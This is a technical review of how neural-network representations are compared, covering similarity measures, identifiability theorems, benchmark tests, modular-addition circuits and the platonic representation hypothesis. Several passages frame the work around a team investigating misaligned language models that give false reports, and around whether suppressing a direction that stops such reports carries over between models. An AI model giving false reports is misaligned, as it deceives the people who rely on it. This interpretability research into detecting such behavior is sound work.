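A network with one hidden unit shows why small weights remove the freedom. It computes y = bax, and the task requires ab = 1. Any nonzero a will do if b = 1/a, but a² + b² is smallest when both weights are 1 or both are −1. Robustness to noise in the weights has the same effect. If each weight has independent noise of variance σ² and the input is 1, the expected squared error is

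σ²(a² + b²) + σ⁴

For small σ, this is about 2σ² when a = b = 1 and about 10,000σ² when a = 100 and b = 0.01. Input noise instead adds (ab)²σ², which is the same for every choice of a. Braun and colleagues proved more generally that weight noise favors only minimum representation-norm solutions, while input noise favors least-squares solutions and so leaves the hidden layer almost unconstrained. Good performance on a second dataset doesn't determine the representation either.

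This makes similarity scores hard to interpret when nobody knows which family a network belongs to. Braun and colleagues let networks drift at random among equally good solutions and measured how well linear regression could predict one network's hidden activations from another's. The score depended more on the families than on whether the two networks computed the same function. Activations from least-squares networks retained so much irrelevant information that they predicted those of other networks well, even networks that computed a different function. Networks from the constrained families predicted least-squares networks poorly even when both computed the same function.

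Nonlinear networks have less freedom of this kind. A ReLU acts on each unit separately, so most choices of G no longer cancel out. Without changing the output, one can still multiply a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number, duplicate a unit and halve the outgoing weights of both copies, or add units whose outputs are never used. Braun and colleagues also trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units to recognize handwritten digits, then adjusted it until its activations on 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants. The adjustment did not change the network's predicted class for any training image.

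These results prove that such networks exist but don't show that training finds them. Braun and colleagues had to search deliberately for the elephants, and ordinary training from small initial weights gave activations organized by digit. Developers commonly use weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which also favors the constrained solutions. Two trained models may therefore be more alike internally than their behavior requires. But the proof that small weights determine the geometry covers only linear networks at minimum error, and language models are not linear.

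### What identical output probabilities imply

Language models have one property that limits the freedom in their last layer. They give a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in their vocabulary, and they compute it with a softmax:

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

Here f(x) is the vector of final-layer activations for the text x, g(y) is the vector of output weights for the token y, and the sum runs over all tokens y′. In *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) proved that two models of this form with identical probabilities have final layers that differ only by an invertible linear map, a property called linear identifiability.

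1. For any two tokens a and b, the sum in the denominator cancels, so log p(a | x) − log p(b | x) = f(x)·(g(a) − g(b)).
2. If a second model, with f′ and g′, gives the same probabilities, then f(x)·(g(a) − g(b)) = f′(x)·(g′(a) − g′(b)).
3. Let M be the width of the final layer. Choose M pairs of tokens and make the differences g(a) − g(b) the columns of a matrix L, and do the same for L′. Then Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x) for every text x.
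4. If L and L′ are invertible, f(x) = Af′(x), where A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ.

Step 4 assumes the diversity condition, which requires at least M + 1 tokens whose output vectors point in enough different directions. When it holds, mean CCA between the two final layers must be 1. CKA can be lower because A can stretch some directions, as G did.

The theorem applies only to the final layer. Roeder and colleagues used SVCCA to compare four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. They found that the models' last layers were much more strongly correlated with each other than three earlier layers were, which is consistent with the theorem. A team looking for the cause of a false report would usually have to examine those earlier layers.

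Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, extended the theorem to models of different widths and dropped the diversity condition. In their version, a linear map relates only the parts of the final activations that affect the output probabilities, and the other parts can differ in any way. They also showed that some linear properties hold either in all models with the same output probabilities or in none. For example, suppose a linear probe on one model's final activations for a text can predict how that model would answer "Is the text written in English?" Then the same kind of probe works on every model with the same output probabilities, provided it relies only on directions that affect the output.

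Two language models from different families meet some of these assumptions. Nearly all language models use a softmax of this form, and their vocabularies are usually much larger than the width of their final layers. GPT-2, for instance, has about 50,000 tokens and a width of at most a few thousand. The extended version also allows the two models to have different widths. But different families usually have different vocabularies, and Marconato and colleagues only conjecture that the result could carry over to the tokens two models share.

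The theorem's least realistic assumption is that the two models assign identical probabilities. They would if both matched the true distribution of text exactly, but Marconato and colleagues give two reasons why this may not happen. A model of fixed width may be unable to represent the true distribution, and a softmax gives every sequence some probability, including sequences that never occur. Models from different families also learn from different data. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to them directly, so it matters whether its conclusion would still hold if their probabilities were nearly identical.

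### When the probabilities are only close

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) showed in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that whether models with similar output distributions also have similar representations depends on how one measures the closeness of the distributions. The usual measure, Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averages the log of the ratio between two models' probabilities. It weights each token by its probability in the first model, so tokens with very low probability in that model hardly count.

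The pentagon arrangement of five features in two units can illustrate their proof. Suppose five inputs have final activations at the corners of a pentagon, and the correct token for each input has an output vector of length ρ that points at the same corner. One model arranges the corners in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the other in the order 1, 3, 5, 2, 4. Both models give the correct token the highest probability and differ only in how they rank the other tokens. For input 1, the next most likely tokens are 2 and 5 in one model and 3 and 4 in the other. At ρ = 3 the KL divergence is 0.65. At ρ = 18 the incorrect tokens have almost no probability, and the divergence is 0.0002. The activations don't change with ρ, and no linear map can predict one model's activations from the other's. CKA, mean CCA, Procrustes similarity and neighbor overlap at k = 2 are all 0.

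In a simulation of the same kind, Nielsen and colleagues lowered the KL divergence from 0.8866 to 0.0001 while mean CCA never rose above 0.001. They also trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with only two final units. Truck images lay between automobiles and ships in one network and between automobiles and horses in another. The two networks had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, and a mean CCA of 0.55. However, the KL divergence between them was about 1.1, so their output probabilities were not nearly identical, and the pair shows only that networks can perform equally well with different geometry. Two units are also very few for representing ten classes, and in other experiments wider hidden layers led to more similar representations.

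Two models with close output probabilities must have similar final layers if the measure of closeness gives unlikely tokens enough weight. Nielsen and colleagues defined a distance based on log-probabilities and proved that, when it is ε, a measure of dissimilarity between the final layers is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of units in the layer. The bound is informative only when it is below 1, so for a layer of 4,096 units ε would have to be less than 1/8,192. The CIFAR-10 networks were too far apart for the bound to be informative even with two units.

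Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, found a simpler guarantee. Logits are the scores f(x)·g(y) that go into the softmax. If d is the root-mean-square distance between two models' centered logits, then

mean CCA ≥ 1 − d² / (Mμ)

where μ is the variance of one model's logits along the weakest of their M main directions. KL divergence also gives a bound if no token's probability ever falls below some minimum τ, because d² is then at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the divergence. With 50,000 tokens, τ can't exceed 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million. The guarantee is useless in practice.

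The 2026 paper also tested the difference in distillation, in which a student model learns to copy a teacher's outputs. On CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, students trained to minimize KL divergence had a mean CCA of 0.515 with their teachers, compared with about 0.76 for students trained to match the logits. Their accuracy was similar, at 48 and 49 percent. On a set of bird images, the KL-trained students classified species as well as their teachers, but a linear probe on their final layers detected attributes such as crest color barely better than chance, even though the teachers' final layers encoded these attributes linearly. The logit-trained students were also closer to their teachers in KL divergence on the bird images, so part of their advantage there may come from a better fit.

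A behavioral test is coarser than any of these measures. It records which outputs two models produce, and perhaps how often each gives a false report, but not the probabilities they assign to every possible token. Two models can therefore give false reports at similar rates without having similar geometry, even in the final layer.

### The same features packed differently

Superposition creates the same problem in earlier layers. The two pentagons can also show how two models each pack the same five features into two units. In both models, a readout with a ReLU can recover whichever feature is active. The similarity scores are still 0 because the models put different features next to each other.

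Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, derived the general formula. Let z hold the strengths of n features, and let two models pack them into fewer units as A₁z and A₂z. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, then for a large number of inputs

CKA ≈ ⟨A₁ᵀA₁, A₂ᵀA₂⟩ / (‖A₁ᵀA₁‖_F · ‖A₂ᵀA₂‖_F)

where ⟨ , ⟩ multiplies two matrices entry by entry and adds up the results. Each matrix AᵀA lists the overlaps between one model's feature vectors. The formula depends only on these overlaps and not on the values of the features.

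If both models pack the same n features at random and independently into m units, with m much smaller than n, their CKA is about m/n. Two layers of 4,096 units that represent the same 65,000 features would have a CKA of about 0.06. Results from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, imply that the features can still be recovered from on the order of k ln(n/k) units if only k features are active at once. For 50 active features out of 65,000, that is roughly 360 units, although the exact threshold may differ by a constant factor.

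The scores can rank a pair of models that shares fewer features above a pair that shares more. With random packing, two models that share all of their 1,000 features and have 100 units each get a CKA of about 0.09, while two that share only 700 of their 1,000 features but have 300 units each get about 0.16. Liu and colleagues found such reversals in simulations. This matters when comparing small and large models, because a small model may have to pack its features more tightly, which lowers the score even if it has all of the large model's features.

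Real models probably don't pack their features independently. Two networks with similar training may arrange them in similar ways, and real features often occur together, which the formula doesn't allow for. Liu and colleagues therefore also tested pretrained models, comparing 630 pairs of layers from the image models DINO and CLIP. For most pairs, the SAE latents of one layer predicted the other layer's activations better than the raw activations did. This would be expected if the layers contained the same features in different packings. But they had trained the SAEs for each pair jointly, with an objective that rewarded latents from one layer for reconstructing the other. The SAEs also had twice as many latents as the layers had units, which gave the regression more predictors. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the method rather than from features the models already shared.

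## Tests in which the right answer is known

Theory shows how similarity scores can mislead, but not how often they do in trained networks. To find out, researchers have tested the measures on networks whose relation they already knew. In most of these tests, they knew how much two networks differed in behavior or training. For a few very small networks, they knew the computation itself. Such tests were rare at first. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of the measures, found little work on whether similar representations go with similar behavior.

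### Sensitivity and specificity

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, judged similarity measures by two standards. A measure should respond to changes that affect what a network can do (sensitivity) and not to changes that don't (specificity). They compared linear CKA, PWCCA and Procrustes distance, mostly on the language model BERT.

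The specificity test compared pairs of 12-layer BERT models that differed only in their random starting values. By PWCCA, layer 7 of one model was farther from layer 7 of the other than from any other layer of its own model. CKA did better, placing the two seventh layers closer to each other than to layer 4 or layer 10 of the same model. Procrustes distance could make this distinction only for layers four or five apart.

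To test sensitivity, they deleted directions from BERT's last layer, starting with those of lowest variance, and trained a probe on the rest to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They counted the damage as detected when a measure gave a larger distance between the damaged layer and the original than between two ordinary retrainings. PWCCA detected the damage once about 55 percent of the directions were gone, when the probe's accuracy had dropped from 80 to 75 percent. Procrustes distance detected it at about 85 percent, when accuracy was down to 70 percent. CKA did not detect it until 97 percent of the directions were gone, which left about 23 of the layer's 768. By then accuracy was 63 percent, and guessing would have given 50. CKA detected the damage so late because it gives low-variance directions almost no weight, as in case B of the four-input example.

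Ding and colleagues then replaced these pass-or-fail tests with a number.

1. Collect representations that differ in some respect, such as the layer or the random seed.
2. Take the one with the highest accuracy on some task as the reference.
3. For each of the others, record how far its accuracy is from the reference's and how far away the similarity measure places it.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the two lists. A value of 1 means that the measure puts the representations in the same order as accuracy does, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated.

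The table gives the results for several of the language tests.

| What differs between the models | Accuracy on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed and layer | Film reviews (probe) | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Pretraining seed and number of deleted directions | Film reviews (probe) | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Sentences that expose a shortcut | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
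| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentences with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentences with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The shortcut test is the closest to the problem faced by the team with two misaligned models. It used 100 copies of one pretrained BERT, fine-tuned with different seeds to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The copies were about equally accurate on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60 percent on sentences designed to catch models that rely on shared words. A model that does so will accept, for example, that "the actor paid the judge" follows from "the judge paid the actor". Ding and colleagues computed the representations from ordinary sentences only, and the distances between them still predicted part of the difference in accuracy on the tricky sentences. This is evidence for the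 measures, because a team also wants to learn about misbehavior that ordinary inputs don't reveal.

The correlations dropped to 0.24 or less when the models also differed in pretraining. For the sentences with numbers, the correlations were not statistically significant at most layers. Results were similarly weak for 100 image classifiers trained from different starting values and tested on 19 kinds of corrupted pictures, where Procrustes distance and CKA had average correlations of 0.06 and 0.04. Ding and colleagues suggest that accuracy may have varied too little in these tests, or that differences from pretraining and from fine-tuning are hard to account for together. Models from different companies always differ in pretraining, so the weakest results come from the conditions most like a comparison between companies.

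### Changing CKA without changing accuracy

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, kept a network's function nearly constant and tried to change its CKA. They began with a theorem. Take a copy of a representation and move some of the inputs a distance c along one direction. If the next layer's weights are perpendicular to that direction, the network's output stays the same. But as c grows, the linear CKA between the copy and the original approaches

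ρ/(1 − ρ) · ‖m‖²/s · √D

Here ρ is the share of inputs that moved, m is their average activation vector before the move, s is the average squared length of all the activation vectors, and D is the effective number of dimensions, which is lower when a few directions hold most of the variance. If one input in 10,000 moves, its activation vector had squared length s before the move, and D is 100, then CKA approaches 1/9,999 × 10, or about 0.001, although the other 9,999 inputs have not moved relative to one another.

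Davari and colleagues confirmed this with an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. In the layer before the output, a linear classifier could sort the representations of 10,000 training images into their classes with about 91 percent accuracy. They shifted the representations of one class in a direction that crossed no class boundary. CKA with the original quickly fell to 0, but a single linear classifier could still sort both versions with more than 90 percent accuracy. Shifting the representation of just one image also lowered CKA, but it had to move much farther.

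In another experiment, Davari and colleagues retrained a network to keep its outputs while changing its CKA map, the table of CKA values between every pair of its layers. The original network was right on 85.9 percent of test images. A version in which all layers were highly similar scored 85.5 percent, and one in which they were as dissimilar as possible scored 85.4 percent. Versions with maps that looked like a goblin and a Christmas tree scored between 85.3 and 85.7 percent. They also made the maps of networks two to five times the normal width match that of a narrow network, which lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points. Other researchers had used such maps to draw conclusions about how wide networks differ from narrow ones.

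When Davari and colleagues plotted the altered activations of the network with highly similar layers, they found that training had moved part of one class far from everything else. This is the method used in the theorem, although nobody had specified it.

CKA can also overstate similarity. Davari and colleagues compared a network trained on correct labels with one trained on random labels and an untrained one. CKA between their early layers was fairly high, but the filters in those layers looked completely different, and probes showed that the layers were not equally useful.

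Most of these cases required deliberate effort, and Davari and colleagues say that some of the changes may not occur in many applications. But related changes do occur unintentionally. Davari and colleagues cite work by Nguyen and colleagues in which a few dominant images caused the high CKA between the later layers of large networks. They advise the most caution when the training procedure is unknown or uncontrolled, as with publicly available pretrained models. A team examining another company's model is usually in that position.

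### Rankings of many measures

Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) put 24 measures through six tests in *ReSi*, using 14 architectures for images, text and graphs (data about linked items, such as papers that cite one another). The right answer comes from the models' predictions in two of the tests, and from how the researchers trained the models or the order of the layers in the other four. In the shortcut test, for example, they added an artificial clue to the training data. The clue matched the correct label every time for one group of models, only by chance for another, and part of the time for the rest. Models in the same group should then have more similar representations than models in different groups.

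The table shows the results for BERT on film reviews. "Neighbor overlap" is Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of shared neighbors by the number of inputs in either list.

| Test | Right answer | CKA | Procrustes | PWCCA | Neighbor overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Similarity falls as the gap in accuracy grows | −0.06 | −0.14 | −0.33 | 0.17 |
| Output | Similarity falls as the output probabilities diverge | 0.48 | 0.40 | −0.32 | 0.54 |
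| Random labels | Models with the same share of random labels are alike | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Shortcuts | Models trained with equally reliable clues are alike | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Augmentation | Models trained on equally altered inputs are alike | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Layers | Nearby layers are more alike than distant ones | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

The accuracy, output and layer results are rank correlations. The other three are areas under a precision-recall curve, which equal 1 if every pair of models from the same group scores higher than every pair from different groups. The shortcut test has at least three groups of five models, so a random ordering of the pairs would give an area of about 0.29 or less.

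The shortcut test matters most to the team because it checks whether a measure can detect which features a model relies on. CKA's score of 0.38 is only a little better than chance. In the same test on the image classifier ResNet18, however, CKA, Procrustes distance and neighbor overlap all scored 1.00, while SVCCA scored 0.55. So a measure can reliably detect a shortcut in one kind of model and barely detect it in another.

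No measure was best on every test. Averaged over all tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Neighbor overlap was best for images, and Procrustes distance was consistently in the upper half. CKA's first place for language is specific to this benchmark, since CKA did worse than both Procrustes distance and PWCCA in Ding and colleagues' deletion and shortcut tests. Preprocessing also affected the scores. Two versions of Procrustes distance that differ only in whether they first scale each representation to the same overall size scored 0.49 and 0.86 in the random-label test on BERT.

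Klabunde and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully control what the models learned. They also compared only final hidden layers, and their largest language model, SmolLM2, had just 1.7 billion parameters.

Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, looked for the similarity measure that best predicts how alike two models behave. They compared 19 image models, including untrained versions of four architectures, on 20 datasets. For each dataset, they trained a linear readout on every model's activations and measured how much each pair of readouts agreed in their predictions and errors. They correlated this agreement with each measure's similarity scores. The average correlation was 0.70 for Procrustes distance, 0.66 for CKA, 0.53 for representational similarity analysis (an older relative of CKA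 from neuroscience), 0.30 for linear regression and 0.22 for CCA.

These figures probably overstate how good the leading measures are. Trained and untrained networks behave very differently, so a measure can reach a high correlation by telling those two groups apart, even if it distinguishes poorly among trained networks. Procrustes distance separated the two groups exceptionally well. The gap between its average scores within and between groups was 3.73 times their spread, compared with 0.57 for CCA and 0.55 for linear regression. Bo and colleagues also measured behavior with new linear readouts instead of the models' own outputs, which favors Procrustes distance because it is mathematically linked to what linear readouts can extract.

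In the same study, soft matching, a measure that pairs individual units across networks, responded strongly to a difference that had little effect on behavior. It separated convolutional networks from transformers by 1.61, more than any other measure. No measure of behavior separated the two architectures by more than 0.61.

Model stitching also measures functional similarity. Researchers feed the activations from one network's early layers into another network's later layers and check whether the combination still works. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) compared stitching with CKA on two image datasets. When the test inputs were images that the first network represents identically to the originals, the two measures could differ considerably.

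Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, tested whether a similarity score can reveal a network's architecture. Neuroscientists often rank artificial networks as models of the brain by how well they predict the activity of neurons. Han and colleagues replaced the brain with a known network and checked whether the top-ranked candidate had the same architecture. Linear regression usually chose correctly, but for several layers in three of the networks it preferred a wrong candidate. In one case the known network was ResNet18, which has no recurrent connections, and regression preferred CORnet-S, which has them. A neuroscientist who trusted that score would have wrongly concluded that the system was recurrent. CKA always ranked the right architecture first, though sometimes by a small margin. The conditions were unusually easy, because the activations were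 free of noise and the right architecture was always among the candidates.

### Two ways to add on a circle

These tests all define the right answer by behavior, training or architecture, and none of them shows which computation a network performs. To find that out, researchers have studied networks small enough that the steps can be worked out.

A common task is modular addition. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 10 + 3 = 1 because the count starts again after 12. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer networks to add numbers modulo 59. The networks learned a vector for each number, and these vectors usually formed circles, with the number a at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/59. The frequency k, a whole number, determines how far apart consecutive numbers lie. The two networks they examined most closely relied mainly on three circles with different frequencies.

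Nanda and colleagues had already found one way a network can add using such circles. Zhong and colleagues call this method the clock algorithm.

1. Place a and b on the circle.
2. Add their angles by multiplying coordinates, as in cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. Give each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct sum.

The second step requires multiplication, which a transformer can do with its attention heads. When Zhong and colleagues fixed the attention at a constant value, the network still learned to add, but it used what they call the pizza algorithm.

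1. Place a and b on the circle.
2. Take the point halfway between them, which lies inside the circle.
3. Use the direction of that midpoint to find the sum.

A 12-hour clock shows why this works. The midpoint between 10 and 3 lies at 15 degrees clockwise from 12, and so does the midpoint between 12 and 1. The midpoint between 4 and 9 is at 195 degrees, exactly opposite. All three pairs add up to 1, and all three midpoints lie on the same line through the center. Every other sum has its own line, and the regions around these lines look like slices of a pizza. The score for an answer c is

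|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor is the distance of the midpoint from the center, which is 0 for numbers opposite each other. On a clock face, the midpoints of 1 and 7 and of 2 and 8 are both at the center, so the algorithm can't distinguish the two pairs, although their sums are 8 and 10. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but pairs that come close give a weak signal. Using several circles solves the problem, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually closer together on another. The pizza algorithm needs absolute values instead of multiplication, which a ReLU network can easily compute because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

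Zhong and colleagues told the two algorithms apart with several tests.

- **Gradient symmetry.** The pizza algorithm depends only on the sum of the two input vectors, so a small change to either one has the same effect on the output. In the clock algorithm, the effect of changing one vector depends on the other. The average cosine similarity between the two effects was 0.99 in the network with constant attention and 0.33 in the standard transformer.
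- **Dependence on distance.** In the pizza algorithm, the score of the correct answer varies with a − b. A measure of how little it does so, which ranges from 0 to 1, was 0.17 for the network with constant attention and 0.85 for the transformer.
- **Isolated circles.** With only one circle left, the network with constant attention was right on 32.8 percent of inputs and failed completely at certain values of a − b. With three circles it reached 91.4 percent, and the transformer reached 100 percent.
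- **Fit to the formulas.** On each of its three main circles, the pizza formula accounted for about 99 percent of the variance in the output scores of the network with constant attention, compared with 75 percent for the clock formula.

Some other networks learned neither algorithm, and many ran several imperfect versions of the pizza algorithm in parallel. Small changes to the architecture or the starting values could change which algorithm a network learned.

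These networks can be used to check the similarity measures. Suppose each network has one perfect circle. If a clock network and a pizza network have circles of the same frequency, the CKA between their number vectors is 1, even though they use the circles differently. If two clock networks have different frequencies, the CKA is normally 0, because waves of different frequency are uncorrelated over the 59 numbers. Mean CCA and Procrustes similarity are also 0. A pair with different algorithms can therefore get the highest possible score, while a pair with the same algorithm gets the lowest. If each clock network has three equally large circles and they share one of them, CKA is 1/3. Comparing output scores instead reveals little of the difference between the algorithms, because the CKA for a clock and a pizza with the same frequency is still 8/π², or about 0.81.

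The choice of frequency also distinguishes two versions of universality. In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai, Chan and Nanda studied small networks that learned to combine the elements of a group, a set with a rule for combining any two members, such as the possible shuffles of a deck of cards. The networks represented each element as a matrix, and multiplying two matrices gave the matrix for the combined element. For modular addition, these matrices are rotations. They found support for weak universality, the claim that networks draw on the same family of features and circuits, but evidence against strong universality, the claim that networks learn the same particular ones. Which matrices a network learned, and in what order, was arbitrary. Two networks can therefore use the same family of features and still have a CKA of 0.

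*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that clock and pizza networks are two versions of one algorithm. It compares them with the Chinese remainder theorem, by which a number from 0 to 14, for example, is fully determined by its remainders after division by 3 and by 5. The modulus 59 is prime, so it has no smaller factors to use this way, but a network can approximate the method. A neuron with frequency 15 repeats its response every 59/15, or about 3.93, numbers. If it responds strongly to a, it also responds strongly to a + 4 and a − 4, so its response approximates a remainder after division by 4. Groups of neurons with different frequencies provide different approximate remainders, which together determine the answer. The paper finds this pattern in one of Zhong and colleagues' pizza networks and in a clock network.

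The two accounts are compatible because they describe the networks at different levels of detail. Both networks combine approximate remainders, but one does so by multiplying and the other by taking absolute values. Which level matters depends on what someone wants to do with the finding. Deleting the main circles would damage addition in both networks. Interfering with the way attention varies between inputs could disable the clock but would not affect the pizza network with constant attention.

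### Recurrent networks with different geometry and similar dynamics

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one step at a time and carries an internal state from each step to the next. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, trained 2,880 recurrent networks for each of three tasks. The networks covered four architectures, two activation functions (the nonlinear function each unit applies), three sizes, four strengths of weight penalty and 30 random seeds for each combination.

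In one task, a network receives occasional values of +1 or −1 on three channels and has to remember the latest value on each, which makes eight possible memories. Maheswaranathan and colleagues searched for fixed points, states in which a network remains if nothing new arrives. A typical network had eight stable fixed points, one for each memory, at the corners of a rough cube. Between them were unstable fixed points, from which a small push sends the network toward one memory or another. They started each network 100 times near each of its fixed points and recorded where it ended up. The resulting transition maps were very similar for all architectures. However, SVCCA grouped the networks by architecture and activation function, and CKA gave similar groupings. Both measures were sensitive to differences in the cube's shape, which had little effect on how the networks stored the memories.

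The agreement between the transition maps is somewhat weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it appears. A network that has to hold eight memories almost inevitably has eight stable states, so part of the agreement comes from the task. The task constrains the unstable points and the routes between memories less, so their agreement is more informative. The comparison also works only for networks with the same number of fixed points. Maheswaranathan and colleagues discarded the others, less than 10 percent of the total, and these may be the ones that solved the task differently.

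SVCCA also produced the opposite error. In a task that required networks to add up one noisy signal and ignore another, trained and untrained networks with ReLU units scored as more similar to each other, on average, than to networks with a different activation function, tanh, even though the untrained networks had not learned the task.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues examined the dynamics near the fixed points and concluded that all the architectures added up the signal in this task in essentially the same way. But the simplest architecture kept the running total along a single direction, while the more complex ones, which have gates that control what the state retains, spread it over many. Suppressing one direction could therefore erase the total in a simple network but only weaken it in a gated one. Similarly, a team that has stopped false reports in one model by suppressing a single direction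 may find that this isn't enough in the next model, even if both models use the same strategy.

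## Surveys of pretrained models and the platonic representation hypothesis

Most of the networks in these tests learned a single narrow task. A large language model learns from a vast range of text, and such a broad task may leave less room for different solutions. Surveys of pretrained models can show whether models built for general use are alike. The most ambitious claim from these surveys is the platonic representation hypothesis (PRH) of Huh and colleagues, which holds that neural networks trained with different objectives, on different data and in different modalities (kinds of data, such as images and text) are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things; in the hypothesis, images and texts are the shadows. If the hypothesis is true, a team that understands one misaligned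 model has a general reason to expect familiar representations in the next.

### The argument for convergence

Huh and colleagues expect models' representations to converge for three reasons. First, fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves fewer suitable representations. Second, if some representation is best for the training objective, a larger model is more likely to be able to express it, whatever its architecture. Third, networks tend to learn simple solutions. Huh and colleagues suppose that this tendency grows with size, which would keep a large model from using its extra capacity for an elaborate solution that other models don't share.

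They also worked out where convergence would end in an idealized world. A contrastive learner is a network that learns to distinguish observations that occur close together in time from observations paired at random. With enough data, its representation f satisfies

f(a)·f(b) = log( P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b)) ) + c

for any two observations a and b, where P(a, b) is the probability that they occur close together and c is a constant. If dogs and leashes occur together eight times as often as they would by chance, the dot product of their representations is log 8, or about 2.1, higher than that of an unrelated pair. Now suppose that every event in the world corresponds to exactly one picture and exactly one sentence. The probabilities are then the same for pictures as for sentences, so a vision model and a language model end up with the same dot products, and their CKA is 1. Huh and colleagues found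 some support for this in the case of colors. Colors that often occur near each other in photographs, and color words that a language model represents as similar, gave roughly the same arrangement as human color perception.

Real pictures and sentences do not correspond one to one. Huh and colleagues point out that a belief in free speech is easy to write down but hard to convey in a picture, and that words may not capture the experience of watching a total solar eclipse. They suggest that two models can agree only as far as their inputs contain the same information.

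The derivation also assumes that both models learn with the same kind of objective. Shi and colleagues, in *From Plato to Aristotle*, proved that a different objective can change the representation. They studied an idealized world with two contrastive learners, one with the objective Huh and colleagues assumed and one with a different contrastive objective. If the squared distance between two inputs is D in the first learner, it approaches 2(1 − e^(−D/2t)) in the second, where t is a fixed setting. Both learners rank all distances in the same order, so their neighbor overlap is 1. But the second compresses long distances, so CKA stays below 1 however much data they receive.

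Shi and colleagues also tested whether more data is enough to make two networks' representations converge. They trained linear autoencoders, which compress and reconstruct their input using only linear layers. Under plain gradient descent, none of 48 pairs came within 0.01 of the maximum CKA at any sample size, and neither did any of 500 pairs with unlimited data, because each network kept some of the stretching from its random starting weights. With weight decay, which penalizes large weights, pairs agreed reliably from 4,096 examples on. The need for weight decay in this setting fits Braun and colleagues' result for two-layer linear networks. However, several of the predictions failed when Shi and colleagues tested them on nonlinear image networks, which often shared their neighbor lists even without weight decay.

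### What Huh and colleagues measured

The first survey compared 78 vision models by their neighbor overlap (mKNN, with k = 10) on 1,000 photographs of places. Huh and colleagues grouped the models by how many of 19 other image tasks they could solve. Models that solved more tasks had more similar representations, while the weak models differed from one another. However, 60 of the 78 were residual networks trained on a wide variety of image collections, many of them synthetic. The weak models may therefore differ because their training images differed, rather than because weak performance allows more varied representations.

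The second survey compared vision models with language models, using 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. The language models were from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. The vision models were transformers of several sizes with five kinds of training, including DINOv2, which learns from images alone, and CLIP, which learns from images paired with captions. Huh and colleagues gave each image to the vision model and its caption to the language model, then measured how much the image's neighbors overlapped with the caption's neighbors. They computed this score for every pair of layers and kept the highest.

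The score rose roughly linearly with the language model's ability to predict text. Language models that agreed more with DINOv2 also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics. CLIP agreed with the language models more than the other vision models did, as expected from its training on captions. Its agreement fell after fine-tuning for image classification. More detailed captions raised the scores.

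The highest score was still only about 0.16, meaning that an image and its caption shared an average of 1.6 of their ten nearest neighbors, compared with 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is mostly noise or a sign of major differences. They also noted that robotics has not shown the same degree of convergence, and that models may resemble one another partly because researchers prefer human-like systems and build for the same hardware. They added that a system built for one narrow purpose may do better with a shortcut than with an accurate representation of the world.

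### Chance similarity in wide and deep models

More capable language models are usually wider and deeper, and both width and depth can raise the similarity score between unrelated representations. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identified both effects and proposed a correction.

A calculation with random numbers shows the effect of width. Let X and Y be tables with n inputs and d units, whose entries are all independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Linear CKA is ‖YᵀX‖²_F divided by ‖XᵀX‖_F · ‖YᵀY‖_F.

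1. YᵀX has d² entries. Each is a sum of n random products, so its square is n on average, and the squares add up to about d²n.
2. XᵀX has d diagonal entries of about n, whose squares add up to dn². It has roughly d² other entries, whose squares add up to about d²n. The total is nd(n + d), and the total for YᵀY is the same.
3. Dividing gives CKA ≈ d²n / (nd(n + d)) = d/(n + d).

With 4,096 units and 1,000 inputs, two tables of noise have a CKA of about 0.80. Bringing this down to 0.01 would take about 400,000 inputs.

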